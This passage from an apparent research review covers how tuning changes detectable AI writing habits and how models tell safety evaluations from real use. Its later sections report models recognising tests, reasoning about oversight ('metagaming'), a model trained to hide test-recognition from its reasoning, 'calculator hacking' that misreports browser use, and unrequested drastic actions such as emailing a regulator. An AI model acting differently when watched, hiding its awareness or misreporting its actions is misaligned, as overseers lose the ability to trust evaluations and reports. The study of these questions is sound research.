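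Diversity fell mainly in meaning. In Think's stories, diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A detector that counts distinct words could easily miss such a change. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found less varied vocabulary and grammar in newer instruction-tuned models than in either human news writing or older base models. But it compared different models from different years, so tuning may not explain the whole decline.

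Preference training has a bias of its own. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people who rate answers tend to favour the ones a base model already finds likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose this preference adds α log π₀(y) to the reward, where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y. With a KL penalty of weight β and no other reward, training to the optimum gives

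π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

If a model ends 60% of its texts with a sentence about the future, and that ending is the only choice it makes, then with α equal to 2β the share rises to 77%, even though nobody asked for the ending. Training on example answers does not inherently push output in one direction. According to the same paper, it can make output too uniform or too varied, and fine-tuning can bring diversity closer to the target from either side.

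There is some direct evidence that these changes help detectors. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained to answer questions with reinforcement learning from human preferences. Its answers improved but became longer, more repetitive, and easier to detect, both for trained classifiers and for word-probability detectors.

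### Whether tuning has to leave a signature

The results of Xu and colleagues have two possible explanations. The signature may be an avoidable by-product of current tuning methods, or GPTZero and Pangram may have been trained on too little base-model text. Both could be partly true, because a base model can have a faint signature and tuning can add a more obvious one.

Detectable differences may be an avoidable by-product of instruction tuning because they depend so much on the data. Olmo 3 lost diversity at different stages of training depending on the example answers used. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's tuning data. A developer could remove those stories. But none of these studies produced an assistant as useful as the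 usual kind and as hard to detect as a base model.

The evidence for a gap in the detectors' training is stronger, at least for smaller models. Originality and the classifiers of Reinhart and colleagues could both recognise base-model text. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, Basani and Chen (2025) trained one detector on human text and on text from eight versions of Olmo 3, including the base model. The detector uses nine statistics that describe how the predictability of words varies through a passage. It correctly classified 97.33% of new texts from the base model, almost matching the 100% for versions with preference training or step-by-step reasoning. The experiment was small, so the difference amounts to only a few texts, and the detector had been trained on other output from every version in the test.

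A fuller experiment could separate these explanations by tuning one base model into several equally helpful assistants with different data, including one trained only on answers by a wide range of people. Researchers would then train a new detector for the base model and for each assistant, using the same prompts, text lengths and sampling settings, and compare the shares of text caught at a 1% false positive rate. If the detectors caught base-model text as often as the assistants' text, the high human scores that Xu and colleagues found would reflect a gap in the older detectors' training. If they caught base-model text much less often, tuning would be adding a signature of its own, and an assistant as hard to detect as the base model would show that developers can avoid adding one. The test texts would need to be short, because every detector might catch nearly 100% of long ones, which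 would hide the difference. The experiment should also include large base models, since Pangram 4 missed nearly all the text from the largest one in its retest.

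## Observations of writing habits in released models

Some habits of AI writing became well known while the models that had them were still in use. If developers trained against those habits, their released models are a public test of the results, but developers seldom say what they trained for. Outside observers therefore either count the habits in published writing, which reflects people's choices as well as model output, or collect new text from successive model versions.

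### Marker words in scientific abstracts

"Delve" is the best-known marker word of AI writing. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) compared word frequencies in more than 15 million PubMed abstracts with predictions based on earlier years, and found that the use of hundreds of style words jumped in 2023 and 2024. Researchers have not settled why chatbots favoured these words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) found only mixed evidence that training on human feedback was responsible.

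In March and April 2024, two widely cited papers listed words typical of ChatGPT, including "intricate", "pivotal" and "showcasing". *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked such words in the abstracts of 1.3 million preprints. The frequency of the listed words began to fall in April 2024, as did that of "delve". The frequency of "significant", which a less cited paper had flagged that spring, kept rising.

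Other researchers attributed the fall in notorious words in abstracts to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have affected abstracts later, and that authors were probably still using AI but removing those words. The timing supports their explanation, although an unannounced change to ChatGPT that spring would have produced the same pattern. The fall is therefore weak evidence about how anyone trained a model.

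*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with articles by nine models on the same topics. Eleven well-known markers, such as "delve" and "landscape", had weakened by an average of 21% to 50%, depending on the model family. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used well-known markers 29% less often than people did. In *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, "delve" no longer distinguished the typical model from human writers in emails, essays or chats.

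For the models' vocabulary as a whole, the evidence best fits displacement, in which new overused expressions replace old ones. Druck found about 3,700 words, phrases and patterns that Astra overused, slightly more than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Of all the expressions that either model overused, only 45% were overused by both. Some of that turnover may be noise, because an expression counts only if a model uses it at least twice as often as people do, and a small change in frequency can determine whether it counts. But Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol, and Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, differences too large to be noise.

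Scientific writing shows a similar pattern. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) found excess AI-associated vocabulary in 89% of open-access biomedical papers at the end of 2025, long after "delve" had become notorious as a sign of AI writing. Less notorious words can also be much more common than "delve". *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) counted 138,183 biomedical papers that used "underscore", only 16% of which also used "delve".

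These counts can't distinguish a model's text from text by people who have picked up its vocabulary. Counts from the wider web have the same problem. In a sample of 490,000 English web pages, Pew Research Center found that words favoured by AI rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to about 26 a year later. Geng and Trotta also found that "is" and "are" had been declining in abstracts, which they attribute to an AI influence too subtle for authors to notice and edit out.

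### The em dash

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would avoid em dashes if users told it to in their custom instructions. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that the company separately confirmed this. Altman's post, quoted in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters*, did not say how often ChatGPT would use em dashes without such an instruction, though many people took the announcement to mean that the habit had ended.

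*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) measured both in early 2026, using ten essays per model under each instruction. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words. Markdown is a set of symbols for formatting plain text with headings, bullet points and bold type.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 |
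| Told to avoid Markdown | 8.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 |
| Also told to avoid em dashes | 3.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 |

Eight published human essays had an average em dash rate of 3.23, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1, which predates the announcement, kept using em dashes even when told not to. GPT-5.4, which came after it, followed the instruction and also used few by default. The samples are small, and GPT-5.4's rate was 1.43 in another run of the unrestricted test, but the gap between the two models is far larger than that.

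Later models used even fewer em dashes. Druck put Astra's rate 88% below that of human articles. Graphite's October update to *AI Tells* (2026) added Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released the previous week. Franzen (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that its rate was 0.015 per 1,000 words, or about one em dash in 67,000 words, compared with 2.92 per 1,000 for Opus 5, which was close to the human rate.

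The near-absence of em dashes also distinguishes Opus 5.5's output from human writing. The most sparing human essay in Freeburg's sample used them 22 times as often as Opus 5.5. A single short article without em dashes is no evidence of AI, because many people write such articles. But a hundred articles of 1,000 words would contain about 33 em dashes at that essay's rate and one or two at Opus 5.5's. Underuse has replaced overuse, which is the overshoot one would expect from a fixed penalty on em dashes.

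Deliberate training is the most likely cause of such a sudden drop, though neither company has confirmed it. Freeburg cites a public statement by Altman that OpenAI had adjusted ChatGPT's em dashes to suit users, so the company can evidently control the rate. Druck told Franzen that developers probably test for well-known habits and try to remove them, but called this a guess. The drop isn't universal. *SlopBench* still found its largest gap between models and people in em dash use, although the age of its human texts may explain part of that gap.

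Readers and writers adapt more slowly than the models. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) recounts that in May 2026, social media users accused Nike of using AI because a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner contained an em dash. Druck told Franzen about a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had typed the em dash on a slide. If people avoid the mark to escape suspicion, the human rate will fall too, and a comparison with articles from before ChatGPT will overstate the current difference. Nobody has measured how many people avoid it for this reason.

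### A habit that the developer explained

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare company account of how its own models picked up a writing habit. After GPT-5.1 came out, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76% of the datasets examined, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin".

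During training, the habit also grew in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks it spread further because developers reused model-written answers as training examples. The company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and still had the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the hidden prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

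Anyone counting mentions of goblins in Codex after that could have seen a drop even if the model's weights hadn't changed. The same could happen with any habit measured through a company's own product. The account doesn't include rates for a model trained after the fix, so it is unclear whether the habit disappeared or shifted to some other creature.

### The rise of "rather than"

While older markers faded, models began to define things by what they are not. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues studied this in natural language processing (NLP) papers in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026). They had three OpenAI models write papers using the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019. The table shows uses per 1,000 words.

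| Author | "Rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors, 2019 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |
| GPT-6 Sol, after revising its paper | 1.84 | 1.77 |

GPT-6 Sol used "rather than" about twelve times per paper, while the human authors averaged one use for every two papers. When the model revised its work after a critical review, it used the phrase slightly less and "X, not Y" considerably more. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that it seldom replaced one form with the other in the same sentence, although the overall change looks like displacement.

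In real papers, the rate of "rather than" rose about sevenfold between 2019 and 2026. "Instead of" became less common, but not by nearly enough to explain the increase. Two NLP researchers judged examples without knowing their source. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses. They seldom agreed on which ones, so the count depends heavily on the reader.

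The cause of the new habit is uncertain. In datasets used for preference training, raters tended to prefer answers with the construction, and open reward models tended to score them higher. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that a rater who sees one answer at a time takes each contrast as a sign of precision and doesn't notice the repetition across a long text. But when they tested Tülu 3, an open model, after each stage of its instruction tuning, the rate didn't rise. There is also no evidence that suppressing "delve" or the em dash caused the new habit. In the models' style as a whole, old signatures disappeared and new ones appeared, which fits displacement, but the two changes may have separate causes.

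Habits can also reverse from one version to the next. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) rated OpenAI's chat models on scales where GPT-4o is zero. For bold and italic text, GPT-5 scored 0.69, GPT-5.1 scored −0.50 and GPT-5.3 scored −0.43. Comparing only GPT-4o with GPT-5.3 would not show the rise in GPT-5.

### The same detectors on older and newer models

Running the same detector on successive models gives a broader measure than tracking any one habit. *SurfacePrint* (Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested several academic detectors on 17 models released between December 2022 and May 2026, using answers to technical questions and other prose. Two of the detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and DNA-DetectLLM, measure word probabilities. The paper's new detector, also called SurfacePrint, ignores the words and counts features of punctuation, Markdown, and mathematical and code formatting. The table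 gives AUROCs. The version of SurfacePrint shown also ignores spaces and line breaks.

| Model | Fast-DetectGPT | DNA-DetectLLM | SurfacePrint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.953 | 0.970 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.976 | 0.969 | 0.928 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.894 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.812 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 0.950 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.968 |
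| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.884 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.956 | 0.922 | 0.967 |

Word probabilities became less informative for OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models, while formatting became more informative for all three companies' models. The first trend could mean that the newer models write more like people, but it could also be a result of how the detectors work. Both word-probability detectors get their probabilities from Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and newer models may have moved away from the wording that Llama rates as likely.

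The second trend may be flawed too, because SurfacePrint was trained on examples from all 17 models. If the newer ones format text alike, it effectively had more examples of their style. A version trained only on GPT-4o mini had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.97 on later flagship models but below 0.7 on models from before 2024, so the newer models do share a formatting style. The style persisted and grew stronger, probably because instruction tuning reinforces it and nobody had much reason to train against it. A short program can strip this formatting from a text.

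Detectors can also give different results on different versions of the same named model. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports that across successive versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the AUROC of a RoBERTa classifier changed by as much as 0.55, while Radar's changed by no more than 0.03. A result for a named model may therefore hold only for the version tested.

A detector's training data can create misleading trends in the other direction. In *LLMTrace* (2025), one detector's F1 score was higher on newer models, by about 0.11 per year, probably because its training data resembled those models' output and contained little text from small older models. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), three generations of language models judged one another's writing. The second generation's accuracy fell only from about 62% on older text to 58% on the newest, and accuracy depended more on the judge's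 generation than on the writer's.

### Outside tests of commercial detectors

Detector companies advertise accuracy of up to 99.6%, a figure that *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes as largely unverified. Accuracy in outside tests is more uneven. In March 2025, *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025) tested six publicly available detectors on text from the Chinese model DeepSeek. Two had very low accuracy and a third reached about 60%. Copyleaks, QuillBot and GPTZero were highly accurate until the researchers paraphrased the text.

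By late 2026, the best detectors did much better on undisguised text. Desai and colleagues reported a 97% detection rate for Pangram 4.1, with no false flags on 9,687 human texts in English. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, so the evaluation isn't independent, although the texts came from public datasets. The study also cites a September 2026 evaluation by another company, Vals AI, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors.

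None of these tests shows how a commercial detector copes with successive models, because companies keep updating their detectors, often without notice. Karr and colleagues tested Pangram 3.2 and Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1, so any difference between their results reflects changes in both the detector and the models. Improvements in a detector can hide that AI text has become harder to recognise. Desai and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having many language models judge who wrote the prose in the same 860 documents. Accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, and because the documents didn't change, the gain came entirely from the models doing the judging.

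Text from released models as a group remained detectably different from human text, even as individual habits appeared and disappeared. The difference can be specific enough to identify the developer. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other developers, no judge model was right more than 35% of the time, and judges usually attributed text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on the larger companies' output. If so, a habit that one company removes could survive in another company's models.

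## Tests and real use: cues that reveal an evaluation

A safety test might ask a model to help with research that it could sabotage, or to work on files that contain evidence of wrongdoing. If evaluation awareness changes how the model acts, the results won't predict its behaviour in real use.

The model under test is the detector. It receives whole interactions, made up of instructions, user messages, documents and software tool output, which come either from a test designer or from real use (called production or deployment by developers). The designer acts as the generator, trying to remove whatever distinguishes tests from real use. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, this detector doesn't learn from the designer's attempts, but each new model may be better at detecting tests than the last, even though nobody set out to train it for that.

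Tests differ from real use partly in whether AI or people wrote the text. In Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, one model writes the instructions, the user's messages and the simulated tool results for the model under test, whereas many real users are people. Frontier models detected AI text well in the study by Desai and colleagues, so a model might recognise a simulated user from the prose alone, although a short chat message provides less evidence. It is unknown how much this cue helps models recognise tests. Researchers could find out by running the same tests twice, with people writing the user's messages in one version.

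Other cues have little to do with whether a human or an AI wrote the text. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that Petri's simulator, without enough guidance, invents suspiciously convenient tools and returns results that look obviously fake. Standard benchmarks have even simpler cues, such as the exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py" that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) mention in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

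### Three ways to measure recognition

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognizes a test is to count its unprompted remarks that the situation may be one. Researchers use another language model to scan for these remarks in the model's answers and, where they can read it, its written reasoning. The count is only a lower bound on recognition, because a model can detect a cue without writing about it. It also depends on how much text the researchers can see. Souly and colleagues found no such remarks from GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning.

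Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) considers the result closer to an upper bound on how often the model would recognize a test unprompted, since a direct question can lead it to look for cues it would otherwise have ignored. This interpretation assumes that the model answers honestly, which *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes as untested.

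The two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two versions of Claude Opus by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. When the institute asked after each interaction, the detection rate rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only the mentions would have made the newer model seem worse at recognizing tests.

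A third approach uses a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models. They recorded how the activations changed when a prompt described the user as an AI evaluator instead of a real person, then measured how far the activations for other prompts lay in that direction. In every model, this measure distinguished honesty-benchmark questions from real user messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best-performing layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions contained no sign that the model was aware of being evaluated. The measure also correlated only weakly with whether a prompt led the model to remark on being evaluated. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a randomly chosen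 direction.

Activations can miss recognition too. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives this breakdown of the turns in the company's behavioural tests:

| Evidence of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear activations | 9.4% |
| Activations only | 6.5% |
| Text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model mentioned being tested in only about one in seven of the turns with clear evidence of awareness. But the activation method missed nearly three-quarters of the turns with a mention, so neither measure can be used to check the other. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

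### What models answer when asked

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked leading models to classify them. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps.

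EvalDetectBench updates the method with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Li and colleagues assembled 20 questions, such as whether an interaction feels as if it "emerged naturally". For each model, they chose the combination of up to five questions that worked best on a fifth of the transcripts. A transcript's score is the share of questions the model answers with "test".

Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newer models scored higher than its older ones. It rose from 0.78 to 0.83 across three OpenAI models and from 0.76 to 0.87 across two Google models. Anthropic's rise from 0.76 to 0.89 is harder to interpret because it compares Haiku, the company's small model, with the much larger Opus.

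The answers depend heavily on the question. On two benchmarks, one of programming and one of professional work, GPT-5.4 answered "test" at most 5% of the time when asked about the motive for the interaction, but more than 89% of the time when asked about its origin. Any direct question may also make a model more likely to suspect a test. Li and colleagues chose AUROC because it is unaffected if suspicion rises equally for both kinds of transcript, but suspicion could rise more for ambiguous ones.

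They also found that a model's own signature can distort the measurement. Six models judged real conversations in which one of the six had written the replies. Since every conversation was real, the identity of the replying model shouldn't have mattered, but it explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Researchers who compare tests of one model with real conversations from another are therefore also measuring a difference between the two models. Li and colleagues recommend taking the tests and conversations from the same model family.

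### Cues from the environment and cues from the task

The UK case study separates two kinds of cues that can make a model suspect it is being tested. *Environment* cues come from how a test simulates the world, such as an implausible tool result, while *task* cues come from the request itself. Souly and colleagues were testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and few real users ask for work like that in their scenarios.

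To isolate the effect of the environment, the researchers took records of their institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A language model summarised each task, and the researchers reran the task in a simulated environment that copied Claude Code's instructions and tools. They showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The most accurate model, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance.

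Results below chance are a warning sign, as they are for text detectors with an AUROC below 0.5. They may partly reflect the signature that Li and colleagues found, because the real transcripts all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from whichever model was judging. A judge could have favoured one model's style without learning much about the environment.

The sabotage tests still looked like tests in the same environment. Sonnet 4.5 rated them less test-like than standard Petri tests in 74% of pairs, but every model that judged them rated them more test-like than real work. The models often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject as reasons. A more convincing environment can't remove that cue, because the stakes are the reason for running the test.

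Suppose a developer runs 10,000 such tests, while the model has a billion real conversations, one in a million of which offers a similar chance to do harm. That makes 1,000 real cases. Even if the tests matched those cases in every detail, a model given these numbers should assign a 91% probability to being in a test whenever such a chance arises. The total variation distance between the tests and real use as a whole would be almost 1, since nearly every test offers a chance to do harm of this kind and almost no real conversation does.

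The tests could still be informative. Souly and colleagues point out that the same tasks will raise the same suspicion if they arise in real use. In the example, the model would also be 91% sure of a test in each of the 1,000 real cases, so that belief would affect its behavior there as it did in the tests. The designer therefore only has to match the real cases of the same task, which is much easier than matching real use as a whole. The argument fails if the real cases contain evidence of being real that the tests lack.

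Spontaneous mentions are harder to count in Petri because its simulator can rewind a conversation and try another approach when the model expresses suspicion. The last version therefore tends to contain less suspicion than earlier attempts, so Souly and colleagues reported rates for the last version, for any version and for the average across versions. By that average, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Yet when asked directly, the preview was 2 to 3 percentage points better at recognising the sabotage tests in some comparisons.

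### Reusing real conversations

A designer can avoid many cues by building the test from real conversations. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The model awaiting release then wrote the next reply. Everything before that reply came from real use, including the user's spelling, changes of subject and reasons for asking.

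The researchers used GPT-5.2 to compare evaluation awareness in real conversations, simulated ones and traditional tests. Fresh copies of the model classified each transcript as a test or real use. Other copies searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for what the researchers call metagaming, which is reasoning about how people might be overseeing or grading it.

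| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 61.87–76.03% (alignment tests only) |

Mentions and metagaming, the two signals in the model's reasoning, were roughly 100 to 1,000 times more common in alignment tests than in real conversations. The ratio was between 67 and 1,489 for mentions and between 516 and 634 for metagaming. The ratio for mentions is probably imprecise because they are so rare in real conversations, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Copies of the model also recognised mathematics and programming benchmarks almost every time.

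All three rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones, so at most about 14% of simulated conversations were classified as tests. The detector's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by at least 93 percentage points for traditional tests, but by at most 9 for simulated conversations. This is the largest reduction in recognition reported in these studies, and it did not require optimising against the detector.

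The comparison was easier than a pre-release test in one respect, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own deployment, where it had written the earlier replies. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that contain an older model's replies, and it might recognise that they aren't its own. Li and colleagues found that the original model's identity still affected scores after they replaced up to the last nine messages of a conversation.

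Williams and colleagues also checked whether the simulations predicted behaviour after release. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several versions of GPT-5. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one version to the next, the simulations predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds where the company also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulations were right 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time.

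Their predictions of exact rates were less impressive, and for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous version. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from technical differences between the simulation and the real product, so a test can look realistic to the model and still give a wrong estimate.

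The method also can't replace tests of rare dangers. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million, and old conversations may not exercise a new model's abilities. Outside researchers also lack access to a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public alternative, WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

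### Simulating tools against a discriminator

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and contact other services. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. They used records of OpenAI employees working with Codex and tested the imitation by giving a model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asking it to choose the real one, a task similar to that of the discriminator in a GAN.

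When the tool simulator had no extra help, the discriminator mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers alternately improved the simulator's and the discriminator's instructions over eight rounds. Success against an improving discriminator is better evidence than success against a fixed one, but only the discriminator's instructions changed, not its weights. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled pairs might still find a difference, as new classifiers did with GAN images.

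### Optimising tests for realism

Test designers can also use the model under test to improve the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues did this with Petri, without changing any model's weights, in a method called critique refinement. The simulator drafts its next action, such as a user message or tool result. A copy of the model under test explains what would make the draft look more like real use, and the simulator revises it. Another copy then chooses the more realistic version. In the main experiments, four drafts each went through two rounds of revision, and the winners competed in a knockout.

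To measure the result, the researchers showed pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, to a copy of the model being tested and asked it which looked more realistic. The table gives the share of pairs in which it chose the test transcript.

| Model under test | Standard Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
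| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The method helped with every model, but all four still ranked the real transcript higher in about three-quarters of pairs or more. Some of that gap comes from the task, because the real transcripts were ordinary chats and coding sessions, while most tests involved unusual dilemmas.

In their second method, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the model inside the real program that developers use, such as Claude Code, and intercepted the messages passing in and out, rather than having the simulator imitate a coding assistant. On a set of coding tests, this raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21% but GPT-5.5's only from 0.1% to 3%. Combining the two methods gave the best result for every model, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

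They also began tests with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each test with its source session, so that the tasks matched. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the better of the two methods still won fewer than 20% of comparisons. Souly and colleagues had found near-chance accuracy in a similar comparison with older models. The two studies used different simulators and transcripts, but the newer models may also be better at telling tests from real use. If so, an unchanged test environment that passes this year could fail next year.

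Longer tests may also be easier to recognise, because every added turn gives the model more evidence, just as extra text helps a detector. Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount of computation on tests of 235 turns, spread over several versions of each conversation, instead of refining 30 turns. The most realistic version of each conversation ranked above a real transcript 18% of the time for Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for critique refinement. The chosen versions were three to five times as long as standard tests, which the researchers suggest could explain some of the low scores.

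### What optimising for realism can damage

Like a text detector's score, a realism score can be over-optimised. The easiest way to make a sabotage test look ordinary is to remove the opportunity for sabotage. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore had judges rate how closely each test kept to its purpose, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating fell from 0.88 to 0.73 when GPT-5.5 was the model under test. The drop was caused by GPT-5.5's advice to the simulator. Only about 9% of its critiques took the test's specific purpose into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. The other models' tests moved less from their purpose, and realism still improved among the tests that kept to it.

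The more realistic tests also provoked different behaviour. In standard tests, GPT-5.5's worst results came largely from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The more realistic tests put less pressure on the model and left a responsible person available, so it raised its concerns through the normal channels. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in them because it more often went along with harmful requests buried in routine work. The models' weaker recognition of the tests can't fully explain these changes, because the situations had changed too.

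Realism scores can overshoot, much as the text models learned to score as more human than people. In an earlier version of the method, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked the tests as more realistic than real transcripts 66% of the time before refinement and 83% afterwards. Refinement had moved the rate further from 50%, the point at which the rankings wouldn't separate tests from real transcripts.

Transfer matters less here than it does with text detectors. A test designer mainly needs to fool one detector, the model under test. In these experiments, copies of that model both guided the revisions and judged the result. But ranking transcripts on request isn't quite the same as being in the middle of a task. The method also gives the model some influence over its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that any model had exploited this, though they didn't investigate it specifically.

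### Training that changes what models write about tests

Ordinary training can make models mention tests more often, even if developers don't aim for that. Heidari and colleagues examined Olmo 3 at each stage of its training. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the share of answers with any sign of awareness of being tested was 0.9% for the base model, 3.4% after training on example answers, 3.8% after preference training and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. The base model's activations already differed between tests and real use. The difference became clearer after training on example answers and changed little after that.

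The increase can be much larger. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which spontaneous awareness of being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite work that traced the tendency of OpenAI's o3 to reason about oversight to reinforcement learning meant only to improve its abilities.

Training can also make a model stop mentioning tests while it continues to recognise them. To demonstrate this, Donnelly and colleagues first trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it judged that it was in a test. They then trained it to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning but keep adding the sign. The table shows how often the original and trained models mentioned that a prompt looked like a test question, and how often the trained model used the sign.

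| Benchmark | Mentions before training | Mentions after training | Answers with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.0% | 20.0% | 99.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 34.5% | 17.0% | 99.7% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 44.5% | 11.0% | 63.2% |

When the instructions stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers to each of these benchmarks, so it reflected more than the format of the questions. Anyone who measured awareness by reading this model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement, but a reader who knew about the sign could still find a signal of recognition in its answers.

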